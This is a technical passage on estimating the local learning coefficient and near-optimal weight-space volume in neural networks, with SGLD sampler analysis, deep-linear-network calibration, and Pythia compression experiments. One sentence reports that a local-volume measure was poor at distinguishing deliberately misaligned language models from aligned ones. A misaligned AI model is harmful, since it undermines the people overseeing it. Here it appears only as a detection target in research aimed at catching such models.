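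The product of two 10 × 10 matrices can represent either map, but its λ is only a fifth lower for the rank-1 map. The values in that row are for the most degenerate exact solution, and other exact solutions can have a higher λ. So whether λ reflects low rank depends on the architecture.

### λ as a target and as a correlate

For a fixed architecture, λ log₂(1/ε) is still the leading-order length of an ideal code adapted to the shape of the basin. Practical schemes come close to this length when the basin lines up with their grid, as it does for the loss w1² when each weight has its own precision. Refitting, rescaling and coordinated rounding each help a scheme use more of the basin.

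Other codes can be even shorter for particular solutions. The code behind λ log n treats every point in weight space as equally likely in advance. At n = 10⁶, its leading term for the full 10 × 10 matrix is about 1,000 bits. A sender could instead state the rank, which takes at most 4 bits, and then send a rank-1 map in factored form for about 190 bits. For a map of rank 10, this code would be only 4 bits longer than the original (calculated for this reference). Only a tiny fraction of matrices have low rank, so stating the rank first rarely helps for a matrix chosen at random. If training favours low-rank matrices, though, λ overstates the number of bits a trained network needs.

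λ may also correlate with the results of practical schemes when we compare networks with the same architecture. Suppose that k weights each have curvature h and that the others are flat. Then λ = k/2 and tr H = hk, so the number of grid levels needed for rounding is proportional to √(hk). If more weights become sensitive during training while h stays the same, λ rises and so does the required number of levels, in proportion to √λ. If training instead makes the same k weights four times as steep, the number of levels doubles and λ doesn't change (derivation made for this reference).

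The bits-per-weight formula instead makes the logarithm of the number of levels proportional to λ, so the number of levels grows exponentially with λ. But when λ/d is as small as in the estimates for language models, that growth is almost linear. Both accounts therefore predict that a network with a higher λ needs more levels, and a strong correlation in an experiment wouldn't by itself show whether the cause is the volume exponent or curvature that rises with it.

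## What the sampled estimate measures in a trained network

Studies of language models report the sampled estimate λ̂ instead of λ, and how close λ̂ is to λ depends heavily on the sampler's settings. With one published choice of settings, basins with λ = 500 and λ = 500,000 give nearly the same estimate.

### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues build on the identity that t times the average excess loss of weights drawn near w* is about λ, where t = nβ. They use the training loss L_n, and they replace the hard edge of the ball around w* with a quadratic pull towards w*, because a boundary is difficult to enforce during sampling. The density of the sampled weights is proportional to

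exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

and the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary minibatch training with added noise:

1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data and multiply it by nβ. Add γ(w − w*), the gradient of the pull.
3. Move the weights against this total by half the step size η, then add independent Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
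4. Repeat many times and record the loss at each step. Discard the early steps, during which the chain is still spreading out from w*.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

Each SGLD step takes about as much compute as a training step, even when the data set is huge, but SGLD lacks the guarantees of slower samplers. If η is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough and λ̂ comes out too low. If η is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the recorded loss is completely flat, because λ̂ can be seriously underestimated if the loss is still rising, even slowly.

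Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a standard sampler that uses the whole data set at every step and rejects some moves to correct for step-size errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two methods gave almost identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The agreement supports using small batches, but it doesn't show that either estimate equals λ, because both samplers target the same localized distribution.

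### Calibration on deep linear networks

Testing the sampled estimate against the true λ requires networks whose λ is known. Deep linear networks meet this requirement because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. These networks have no activation functions, so they can compute only linear maps, but their minima are often singular.

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million weights, with up to 40 hidden layers in the largest class. They completed 93 to 100 experiments in each of the smaller classes and 54 in the largest. They reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to make the networks more realistic. They generated the data from each network so that its weights were an exact global minimum. The chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and they used only the last tenth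 for the estimate.

The estimates closely followed the exact values across all six classes. They also did so when Lau and colleagues first trained a network for 50,000 steps and started the sampler from the trained weights, as one has to with a real network. Furman and Lau tracked the estimate while training deep linear networks, whose loss falls in stages as they learn maps of increasing rank. The estimate rose at each stage.

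Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient of the most degenerate global minimum, whereas Lau and colleagues sampled around a randomly chosen one. They expected the global minima to have similar local coefficients but were not certain. The coefficients can differ considerably. For example, the formula gives 40 for the product of two 10 × 10 matrices that must represent a rank-1 map. But at a minimum where the first matrix is invertible, small changes to the second can produce any small change in the map, and the local coefficient is 50 (calculated for this reference). At such a minimum, a perfect estimator would appear to be 25% too high. The calibration is therefore stronger evidence that the estimates have the right scale than that their exact values are correct.

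Nobody can check how accurate the estimator is for transformers, the architecture of current language models, because nobody has exact values of their local learning coefficient λ. Furman and Lau say that its accuracy can't be checked for nonlinear networks in general until mathematicians derive exact values for them.

The settings also differ greatly between the two kinds of network. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a suite of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The table compares the largest networks in each study (nβ for the linear networks and the ratios were calculated for this reference).

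| | Deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Localization strength, γ | 1 | 300 |
| Inverse temperature, nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| γ/nβ | 0.000014 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 |
| Exact λ available | yes | no |

With Watanabe's rule β = 1/log n, which Lau and colleagues followed, an nβ of 30 corresponds to only about 150 data points (calculated for this reference). Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and make the samples insensitive to the basin's shape. They recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong.

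### The estimate at a quadratic minimum

The effect of these settings is easy to calculate when the loss is quadratic. Let h_1, …, h_d be the curvatures at w*, and let w_i be the distance moved along the corresponding direction. The exponent of the sampled density is then −½ Σ (nβh_i + γ)w_i², plus a constant, so w_i is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). On average it raises the loss by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

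λ̂ = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + γ/nβ)

This derivation was made for this reference. Without the ½, this sum has the same form as the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, where a quadratic penalty also keeps coefficients small.

Every direction with positive curvature, however small, adds ½ to the true λ. A direction adds close to ½ to the estimate only if its curvature is well above a cutoff of γ/nβ. At the cutoff it adds ¼, and far below it adds almost nothing. With the Pythia settings, the cutoff is 10.

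Suppose one basin has 1,000 directions of curvature 100 and another has a million directions of curvature 0.01. All other directions are completely flat, so the true coefficients are 500 and 500,000. The table gives the estimates, calculated for this reference, from a chain that has run long enough to settle.

| γ | nβ | Cutoff curvature | λ̂ for 1,000 directions of curvature 100 | λ̂ for 1,000,000 directions of curvature 0.01 |
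|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 10 | 455 | 500 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 45,000 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 455,000 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 0.000014 | 500 | 499,000 |

In the top row, the estimate for the second basin is a thousand times too small, and the two basins look about equally complex. The first basin's estimate hardly changes with the settings, because its curvatures are above the cutoff in every row.

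If γ stays fixed and β follows Watanabe's rule, the cutoff shrinks as n grows, and λ̂ approaches d/2 at any regular minimum. The low estimates come from combining a small fixed nβ with a large γ.

Degenerate directions cause a similar problem. For a single weight with K = w⁴, λ is ¼, but the Pythia settings give an estimate of 0.001. They also give 0.001 for a quadratic direction with curvature 0.02, although its λ is ½ (calculated for this reference). Under these settings, the estimate doesn't distinguish a quartic direction from a quadratic one with low curvature.

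### Strong localization and the Hessian trace

If every curvature is far below the cutoff, the pull towards w* determines the spread of the samples and the loss hardly affects it. Each weight then varies like Gaussian noise with variance 1/γ, and the formula reduces to

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ) tr H.

This is nβ times ½σ² tr H, the expected increase in loss from Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 1/γ on every weight. At the Pythia settings, the noise has standard deviation 0.058 and the estimate is tr H/20. The second basin has a trace of 10,000, so its estimate is 500. When there are curvatures on both sides of the cutoff, λ̂ roughly counts the steep directions and adds up the curvatures of the gentle ones.

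A strongly localized estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as the trace. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of a·ReLU(bx) differ only by rescaling, and λ is ½ at both points, but the estimates at the Pythia settings are 0.14 and 0.48 (calculated for this reference).

Furman and Lau tested this kind of rescaling on a small ReLU network. They scaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and λ̂ stayed the same apart from statistical error. They matched each layer's step size to the rescaling, because the sampler would otherwise have needed impractically small steps. The quadratic formula predicts this invariance as long as the curvatures that matter stay well above γ/nβ, but not for a cutoff of 10.

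Curvature also affects comparisons between networks with identical settings. If every curvature in the second basin doubles, its estimate rises from 500 to 998, while λ doesn't change. The same doubling raises the first basin's estimate only from 455 to 476 (calculated for this reference). A rise in λ̂ during training could therefore mean that more directions have become important or that the same directions have become steeper.

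### Temperature and patterns in the data

Chen and Murfet ask which features of the data can influence the estimate. They apply a version of the singular value decomposition to the table of probabilities that a piece of text follows a given context. This splits the table into patterns, called modes, each with a singular value that measures its strength. In a large text data set, for instance, one strong mode connects contexts such as "in order" and "in response" to the next word "to". Dropping the weak modes and taking the closest valid probability distribution gives a simplified version of the data, called the effective distribution.

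Their theorem compares two SGLD chains that start at the same point and receive the same random noise. One uses gradients from the real data and the other uses gradients from the effective distribution. Suppose the two gradients never differ by more than a small amount A. At each step, the difference pushes the chains apart by a little, while the pull towards w* brings them back together. With a constant step size and large enough batches, the distance between the chains is then very likely to stay below about

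A/(γ/nβ − M),

where M limits how quickly the gradient can change from one point to another. The condition is that M must be smaller than γ/nβ. If the chains stay close together, their losses do too, so the weak patterns barely affect the sampled average.

The inverse temperature sets the resolution of the estimate through this bound. With γ = 300 and M = 5, for example, the chains stay within A/25 of each other at nβ = 10 and within A/5 at nβ = 30. At nβ = 60 the denominator is zero, so the theorem gives no bound (calculated for this reference). At low nβ, weak patterns can barely move the samples, so λ̂ describes the loss for a coarser version of the data.

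This would also explain why estimates for language models can be stable even though training never reaches an exact minimum. The network may have learned the strong patterns while the loss still slopes slightly towards learning weaker ones, and a sampler at low nβ wouldn't follow that slope.

The result guarantees that the estimate is insensitive to some patterns, but not that raising nβ will make it sensitive to them. It also assumes that A is small. Chen and Murfet argue that this is reasonable because a model with limited capacity has little gradient for learning rare associations, and because networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. They acknowledge that needing large batches is a weakness of their treatment, since SGLD normally uses small ones.

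The theorem requires M to be at least as large as the steepest curvature, so at a quadratic minimum it applies only if every curvature is below the cutoff γ/nβ. λ̂ then lies between (nβ/4γ) tr H and (nβ/2γ) tr H (derived for this reference), so when the theorem guarantees that λ̂ is insensitive to weak patterns, λ̂ is also close to a rescaled Hessian trace.

### The scale of the estimates for language models

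Urdshals and colleagues list the small size of their estimates, which are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, among the serious problems with current practice. For λ = 500 and a million data points, the leading term of the description length is only about 1.2 kilobytes. That is less than a page of text, and language models memorize far more of their training data than that. This is a good reason not to interpret the estimates literally, though it isn't a contradiction, because the terms that don't grow with n could be very large.

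Under the quadratic formula, an estimate of 500 barely constrains the true λ. A minimum with 1,000 very steep directions would produce that estimate, and so would a regular minimum of a model with 6.9 billion weights in which every curvature was about 0.0000014. In the second case, the true λ would be 3.45 billion (calculated for this reference).

Small estimates also appear in other networks. Lau and colleagues found values around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights trained on handwritten digits, and the values varied little between training runs. They found similar stability in a small transformer with 3.4 million weights. This stability is useful for comparisons, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a biased estimator can also give consistent results.

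Short chains may lower the estimates further. Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains per estimate, with 200 steps for models below a billion weights and 100 steps for larger ones. Even so, a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU. After k steps of plain SGLD at a quadratic minimum, the variance in a direction of curvature h has reached a fraction

1 − exp(−ηk(nβh + γ))

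of its final value. For the largest model η was 0.000003, so after 100 steps the fraction would be 9% in a nearly flat direction and 63% in a direction of curvature 100. The two example basins, whose long-run estimates are 455 and 500, would give about 286 and 43 at the last step. The smallest model had a step size more than 300 times as large and twice as many steps, so its chain would have had time to settle (calculated for this reference).

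These figures are only a guide, because Urdshals and colleagues used a variant of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients, which changes how fast the chain spreads. But the calculation still shows that estimates for models of different sizes may not be comparable.

The same limit can apply to long chains. In the calibration on the largest linear networks, η was 0.00000002, so even 50,000 steps would have left a direction of curvature 0.01 at about half its final variance. The 499,000 in the earlier table would have been about 250,000 (calculated for this reference). The calibration could still succeed because the directions that matter in those networks are probably much steeper. Each input was spread between −10 and 10, so a single linear layer with half the squared error as its loss would have a curvature of 33 in every direction.

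Urdshals and colleagues also say that the estimates depend on the inverse temperature β. In theory, the factor nβ should cancel the temperature's effect on the samples, but they found that in practice it doesn't. One reason, which follows from the quadratic formula, is that the two effects cancel only for directions well above the cutoff. Only Watanabe's β = 1/log n has a theoretical justification, but they say it was too small for stable estimation in their experiments.

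They respond by comparing only checkpoints of the same model, sampled with identical settings. They hypothesize that temperature doesn't distort these comparisons. They also argue that the link they find between λ̂ and compressibility is independent evidence that the estimates contain real information. λ̂ rises smoothly during training for most of the models, but not for the smallest ones, which have 14 to 70 million weights. In their factorization and noise experiments, they excluded the last checkpoint of the 14-million-weight model, where the estimate was very large and they suspected unstable training.

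### The excess loss of the sampled networks

The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average amount by which the sampled networks' loss exceeds the trained network's. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 300 means that the samples' loss was on average 10 nats higher.

How bad this is depends on whether the loss is an average over tokens or a sum over a context of 2,048 tokens. Urdshals and colleagues call L_n the usual per-token loss when they set up their theory. When they discuss the assumption of independent data, they treat a whole context as one data point, which would make the loss a sum. They don't specify which they used when describing the sampler's settings. The table gives the excess loss per token under both interpretations, calculated for this reference.

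| λ̂ | If L_n is an average per token | If L_n is a sum over each context |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 nats | 0.0016 nats |
| 300 | 10 nats | 0.0049 nats |
| 500 | 16.7 nats | 0.0081 nats |

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. If L_n is an average per token, a loss 10 nats above the trained model's would probably make the sampled networks worse than random guessing, and λ̂ would describe how the loss rises far outside the basin.

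If L_n is a sum, the samples perform almost as well as the trained network, as the theory requires. The inverse temperature per token is then about 61,000 instead of 30, and the cutoff curvature per token is about 0.005 instead of 10. Directions that curve too gently to count with a cutoff of 10 could count fully with a cutoff of 0.005.

L_n is more plausibly a sum than an average, because the sampled networks would then still work. A sum also matches the training loss in Chen and Murfet, which adds up the loss over the tokens of each context. But under either reading, the samples' excess loss does not match the tolerance of 0.5 nats that Urdshals and colleagues use in their main compression experiments. An estimate of 300 corresponds to an excess loss 20 times larger than this tolerance if L_n is an average, and about 100 times smaller if it is a sum. Publishing the average sampled loss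 next to each λ̂ would show which reading is correct.

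## Measuring near-optimal volume directly in trained networks

Researchers use λ̂ to estimate how fast the near-optimal volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. They can also measure the volume itself at several tolerances, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* for a Pythia language model with 31 million weights. The volume was extremely small, and it shrank far faster than LLC estimates for such models would suggest.

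### Measuring along random lines

The method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Starting at the trained weights, they picked a random direction and found how far they could move along it before the loss reached a cutoff of 0.1. If r is this distance, the volume of a region with d dimensions is

V = ω_d × (average of r^d over all directions),

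where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. They estimated the average from 3,000 random directions.

They wanted to know why training so rarely finds solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. To produce such solutions, they "poisoned" the training by adding a second set of examples and rewarding the network for getting them wrong. On a data set of photographed house numbers, a normal network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%. The regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, about the number of parameters in a network they trained on another image set, a region only 9% wider in every direction has 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume (calculated for this reference).

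Scherlis and Belrose kept the lines but replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the perturbed network, averaged over a set of inputs. This is stricter, because a perturbed network may have the same loss as the original and still make different predictions. The KL divergence needs no labels and is zero at the trained weights even if training stopped before reaching a minimum.

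Their region contains every point for which the divergence stays below the cutoff all along the straight line from the trained weights to that point. Mathematicians call this shape a star domain. It leaves out good weights that can be reached only by a curved path. For example, the good settings of a·ReLU(bx) lie along the curve ab = 1, and a straight line soon leaves that curve.

### Why the estimate usually falls short

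A few very long directions can account for nearly all the volume, and random lines almost never point along them. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with radius 1 in half of them and radius 100 in the other half. Its volume is 10^1000 times that of the unit ball. A random line has about equal components in both halves, so it reaches the boundary at a distance r of only about 1.41, and r^1000 is about 10^150. Even the largest value of r^1000 from 3,000 random lines would probably be below 10^200 (calculated for this reference). Scherlis and Belrose show that the squared radius along a typical line is close to the harmonic mean of the ellipsoid's squared radii, whereas the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger.

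The average of r^d over infinitely many lines would still be exactly right. With any practical number of lines, the average is close to the largest sample and far too small. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so the result is in practice a lower bound on the volume.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound by preconditioning, which samples more lines along flat directions. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, measure the radius r along v, and average (r/|v|)^d instead of r^d. Dividing by the length of v corrects for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid, the ideal P divides the short directions by 10 and multiplies the long ones by 10, so every line gives exactly 10^1000.

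The ideal P isn't known for real networks, so they tried several approximations on a network with 4,810 weights. Since overestimates are so unlikely, they could treat the largest result as the most accurate. The full Hessian did hardly better than no preconditioning, which surprised them. Its diagonal did much better, and so did the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which takes little extra compute because the Adam optimizer already tracks it during training. They used Adam's average for the larger networks. It gave results several standard deviations above most of the plain samples, so drawing more plain samples would probably not have closed the gap.

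Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that it is unclear how close even the improved estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest checking them with the Langevin sampler used for λ̂. Adding up the average excess loss over a range of inverse temperatures would give the change in log Z, a smoothed version of the log volume, whereas an LLC estimate uses just one inverse temperature.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, use another method that doesn't depend on lines staying inside the region. At each distance from the trained weights, they average exp(−100 × loss) over all directions. They estimate this average by starting with many random directions, introducing the loss weighting in stages, and concentrating on the lower-loss directions at each stage. On a single-layer model for which they could calculate the answer independently,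 the estimates approached the theoretical curve as the number of weights grew from 40 to 320.

They then applied the method to networks with about 2,500 weights. When neighbouring training points often had different labels, the low-loss volume contracted sharply close to the solution. Further out, it changed slowly for all the data sets. A volume measured at a single cutoff would not show where the contraction happens.

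### A Gaussian in place of ordinary volume

Another problem with ordinary volume is that it is often infinite. In a data set of handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used, some pixels were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the outputs on those images.

They therefore measure each region by the probability that randomly initialized weights, drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, would land in it, so no region can have a measure above 1. They call this probability the local volume. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI, their research group, notes that one could instead centre the Gaussian on the trained weights, where the quadratic pull in LLC sampling is also centred. Centring it on zero gives the probability of finding the trained network by chance.

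Using a Gaussian to measure local volume affects what the result means, because the volume falls both when the region gets narrower and when training moves the weights further from zero, where the Gaussian density is lower.

### Results for Pythia and ConvNeXt

For the Pythia model, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats measured on about 11,000 tokens of text, the local volume was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). It dropped quickly at the start of training, then fell smoothly at a roughly exponential rate. Preconditioning raised the estimates modestly at every checkpoint without changing the trend.

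Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10, one normally and one poisoned by Huang and colleagues' method. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger local volume, probably because the poisoning held back its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its performance on ordinary test images and on the poison set diverged strongly, and its volume dropped below the normal network's. Its final volume was smaller both with and without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when they measured volume on clean training images, on which the two networks performed equally well.

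This supports the idea that networks that fit their data in needlessly complicated ways take up less of weight space. But a larger volume doesn't necessarily mean better generalization. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirmed that poisoned solutions have smaller volumes, but they also trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data. Networks trained on 60 images of handwritten digits reached about 67% test accuracy, compared with about 98% for those trained on all 60,000. Yet the less accurate networks had far more volume when both were measured by their loss on the 60 images. In a grokking experiment, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose.

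EleutherAI's own attempts to use local volume were disappointing. In tests on modular addition, networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. In a later post, EleutherAI reported that the measure was mediocre at telling deliberately misaligned language models from aligned ones. As a detector of anomalous inputs, it scored 0.38, where 0.5 is chance, while the best method scored 0.76. The group said it had no plans to continue the work.

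### Why the exponent came out at half the number of weights

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the Pythia measurement at many cutoffs and found that the local volume followed a power law. Its exponent was consistent with d/2, half the number of parameters, or about 15 million. They found the same pattern for ConvNeXt at cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. A regular minimum would have this exponent, but Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that researchers measuring the LLC don't see it in practice. LLC estimates for Pythia models are in the hundreds.

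They offer two possible explanations. One is that the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss. This can be true, since changing the weights in some direction may change the network's predictions without changing its loss. But the two exponents are equal if the data are realizable.

The KL divergence they measured was also highly degenerate. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and this model has a separate vector of 256 input weights for each. A text of 11,000 tokens leaves at least 39,000 of those vectors unused, which means about 10 million weights, a third of the model, have no effect on the measured divergence. The exact λ for this divergence is therefore at most about 10 million (calculated for this reference), so the choice of divergence can't explain an exponent of 15 million.

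Scherlis and Belrose's other explanation is that the Gaussian smoothly limits how far the flat directions extend. This makes no difference to the exponent in the limit of small cutoffs, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker make explicit by defining the LLC with an arbitrary prior over the weights. At a finite cutoff, the Gaussian lowers the exponent, but the explanation requires an increase. A direction whose width is set by the Gaussian keeps that width as the cutoff shrinks, so it adds nothing to the exponent. To add ½, its width would have to shrink like √ε. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing their explanation by replacing the Gaussian with a quadratic term in the cost, but that term would give every flat direction positive curvature, so it would produce d/2 whether or not the explanation was right.

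A simpler explanation is the estimator itself. If the divergence is quadratic near the trained weights, it rises as r² along every line that has any component in a curved direction. The radius at which it reaches ε is then proportional to √ε, and r^d to ε^(d/2), even if most directions are flat. Preconditioning changes which lines one measures but not this scaling. The Gaussian can lower the exponent only if the lines extend far enough for it to matter.

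For example, suppose that the divergence K is the sum of the squares of ten weights out of 1,000, and the reference is a standard Gaussian centred on w*. At ε = 0.01, the region where K < ε has a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, which shrinks with an exponent of 5. A typical random line gives an estimate of about 10⁻¹²⁸⁵ and an exponent of 500 (d/2). So the measured exponent of d/2 shows that the divergence rises quadratically along the sampled lines, not that the minimum is regular.

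Some of the disagreement may be real, though, because the two methods work at very different scales. If λ were 15 million, an average excess loss of 0.01 nats would require an inverse temperature of about 1.5 billion, whereas the Pythia LLC estimates used at most about 61,000 per token. At a cutoff of 0.01 nats, moving all 31 million weights can raise the loss by only 0.01 nats in total, so even very gentle curvature limits how far they can move. Such gently curved directions add very little to the LLC estimate, so a minimum with millions of them could have a λ̂ in the hundreds and a volume that shrinks with an exponent in the millions.

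*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats quantities sampled during training primarily as finite-scale measurements. Neither the d/2 slope nor the small λ̂ establishes the limiting value for Pythia.

### Thirty-nine bits per weight

The local volume can also be read as a description length, using the "bits-back" argument of Hinton and van Camp. The sender picks a random network from the region and transmits its weights precisely, which takes many bits. But the sender can use the bits of another message to make the random choice. After decoding the data and working out the region, the receiver can reconstruct the choice and recover that message. Subtracting the recovered bits leaves a net description length of log₂(1/P), where P is the region's probability under the reference Gaussian, provided that the sender samples from that Gaussian restricted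 to the region.

For Pythia this comes to 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes. Unlike λ log n, this total includes the bits needed to locate the basin. It works out to about 39 bits for each of the 31 million weights (calculated for this reference). Storing each weight as a 16-bit number would take 62 megabytes, less than half as much.

The two codes use different reference measures, so the comparison doesn't prove that the volume estimate is wrong. A 16-bit format can store large and small weights in the same number of bits, but a code based on a Gaussian centred on zero needs many bits for a weight far out in the tail, even if the weight is specified coarsely.

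We can estimate how much of the 39 bits comes from this effect. Suppose that random noise of standard deviation s on every weight raises the divergence to the cutoff, and that the typical weight is k times the Gaussian's standard deviation σ. A random line without preconditioning then gives a cost of about

log₂(σ/s) + 0.72(k² − 1) bits per weight.

If the weights were of typical size for the Gaussian (k = 1), a code length of 39 bits per weight would mean that noise a trillion times smaller than the weights noticeably changes the model's predictions. Rounding to 16 bits changes each weight by about 0.0002 of its value. If the model tolerates errors of that size, precision accounts for only about 12 of the 39 bits, and the typical weight would have to be six or seven standard deviations from zero to account for the rest (derivation made for this reference). A Gaussian fitted to the trained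 weights would then give a much shorter code for the same region.

Part of the excess probably comes from the estimator. The 10 million input weights of unused tokens can take any value, so a tight code would use no bits for them. But a measured exponent of d/2 means that halving the cutoff adds half a bit for every weight, including these. The 39 bits are best read as an upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify this region under this Gaussian, and the true number could be far lower.

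## Compression and noise experiments on trained networks

The most direct way to find out how many bits a network's weights need is to round them and measure how much the loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues did this with the Pythia language models in October 2025, and also factorized the models, added noise to them and pruned them. Models with a higher λ̂ usually tolerated less compression. But λ̂ and the difficulty of compression both rise during training, so it is hard to tell whether one explains the other.

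### How the Pythia models were rounded

Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. Before compressing a model, they merged the scaling weights of its normalization layers into the layers that follow. This doesn't change the function the model computes, but it changes the sizes of some weights, which affect how much damage rounding does.

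Their rounding scheme has two settings, a clipping value m and an even number n_q. Any weight above m or below −m moves to the nearer of those limits, and every other weight moves to the nearest multiple of

Δ = m/(n_q/2 − 1).

A weight can take n_q − 1 values, and the scheme counts as log₂ n_q bits per weight. With n_q = 8, for example, the step Δ is m/3 and a weight can take seven values from −m to m. The coarsest usable grid, n_q = 4, has only the values −m, 0 and m and counts as 2 bits per weight.

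A small m gives finer steps for typical weights but clips the largest ones. For each n_q, Urdshals and colleagues searched for the m that gave the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q at which rounding raises the loss by no more than the tolerance ε. They set ε to 0.5 nats because the curves of loss against n_q bend near that point. This tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens falls by 39% (calculated for this reference).

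### The linear fits

The critical n_q rose with λ̂. Urdshals and colleagues fitted a separate straight line to each model, and each line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the critical n_q (R² ≥ 0.98). Because each model has its own line, the result describes how a model changes during training, not how models of different sizes compare.

The fits don't cover every checkpoint. The rounding procedure failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 and 70 million weights, so those points are missing. Urdshals and colleagues also left out some of the remaining points without giving a rule. They describe the relationship as linear over "a large fraction of training steps". Dropping points off the line raises R², so the 0.98 applies to the part of training where the relationship is linear.

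Repeating the analysis at three tolerances gave curves of similar shape. Setting m to the largest weight in the model, instead of searching for the best value, still gave a critical n_q that rose with λ̂, but the linear fits were worse. Urdshals and colleagues suggest this is because the search probes the loss near w* better. Outlying weights could also be responsible, since without clipping the critical n_q can depend heavily on one unusually large weight. If the largest weight is 5, a step of 0.1 requires n_q = 102, while clipping at 0.5 gives the same step with n_q = 12 (calculated for this reference).

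### Factorization, noise and pruning

For factorization, Urdshals and colleagues applied the singular value decomposition to all the matrices in selected layers and dropped a fixed fraction of the singular values. They avoided the first and last layers, consecutive layers, and the large matrices that convert tokens to and from the model's internal vectors. They then measured the compression fraction, the number of weights after factorization divided by the number before. A higher critical fraction means the model is harder to compress.

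This method can't compress small models much. In the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the two token matrices hold about 26 million of them, so the compression fraction can't fall below about 0.83 even if factorization removes all the other weights. Factorizing a matrix also saves space only if enough singular values are dropped. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, and its factored form has 2,001 numbers for each singular value kept, so the factored form is smaller only if more than half of the singular values are dropped (calculated for this reference).

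The critical fraction mostly rose with λ̂, but in the largest model it levelled off late in training. Urdshals and colleagues note that the bend in that model's loss curves had moved to between 1 and 1.5 nats by then, so a tolerance of 0.5 may no longer have been suitable.

Urdshals and colleagues added Gaussian noise in two ways. Absolute noise has the same standard deviation σ for every weight, and relative noise has a standard deviation of σ times the weight's value. For relative noise, the critical σ mostly fell as λ̂ rose, so models with a higher λ̂ generally tolerated less noise. For absolute noise, the relationship was more complicated, which they attribute to changes in the size of the weights during training.

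Their pruning experiment removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They set the weight matrices of randomly chosen heads to zero, retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recorded the lowest training loss during retraining. They didn't compare critical values with λ̂ because the curves of loss against the fraction of heads kept were too rugged. Choosing heads at random may have contributed, since a single draw can remove an important head, and taking the lowest loss from a noisy series may have too. The missing comparison is unfortunate because retraining lets the network move elsewhere in its basin, and λ should matter more for compression with retraining than for rounding without it.

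| Method | Critical value | Relationship with λ̂ | Missing checkpoints, apart from those after step 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, best m | smallest n_q | rises, R² ≥ 0.98 over part of training | step 90,000 for 14M and 70M; some points left out of the fits |
| Rounding, m = largest weight | smallest n_q | rises, less linear | step 90,000 for 14M; some points left out of the fits |
| Factorization | fraction of weights kept | mostly rises; flat late in 6.9B | step 90,000 for 14M |
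| Relative noise | largest σ | mostly falls | step 90,000 for 14M |
| Absolute noise | largest σ | mixed | step 90,000 for 14M |
| Head pruning | not calculated | not compared | none |

### Training time as a common cause

Except in the smallest models, λ̂ rises smoothly with the training step. The critical n_q also rises smoothly for most of training, and Urdshals and colleagues observe that its curves look much the same plotted against λ̂ or against the step. They say this is expected, since λ̂ increases during training. The step number might therefore predict the critical n_q about as well as λ̂ does, but they report no fits against the step.

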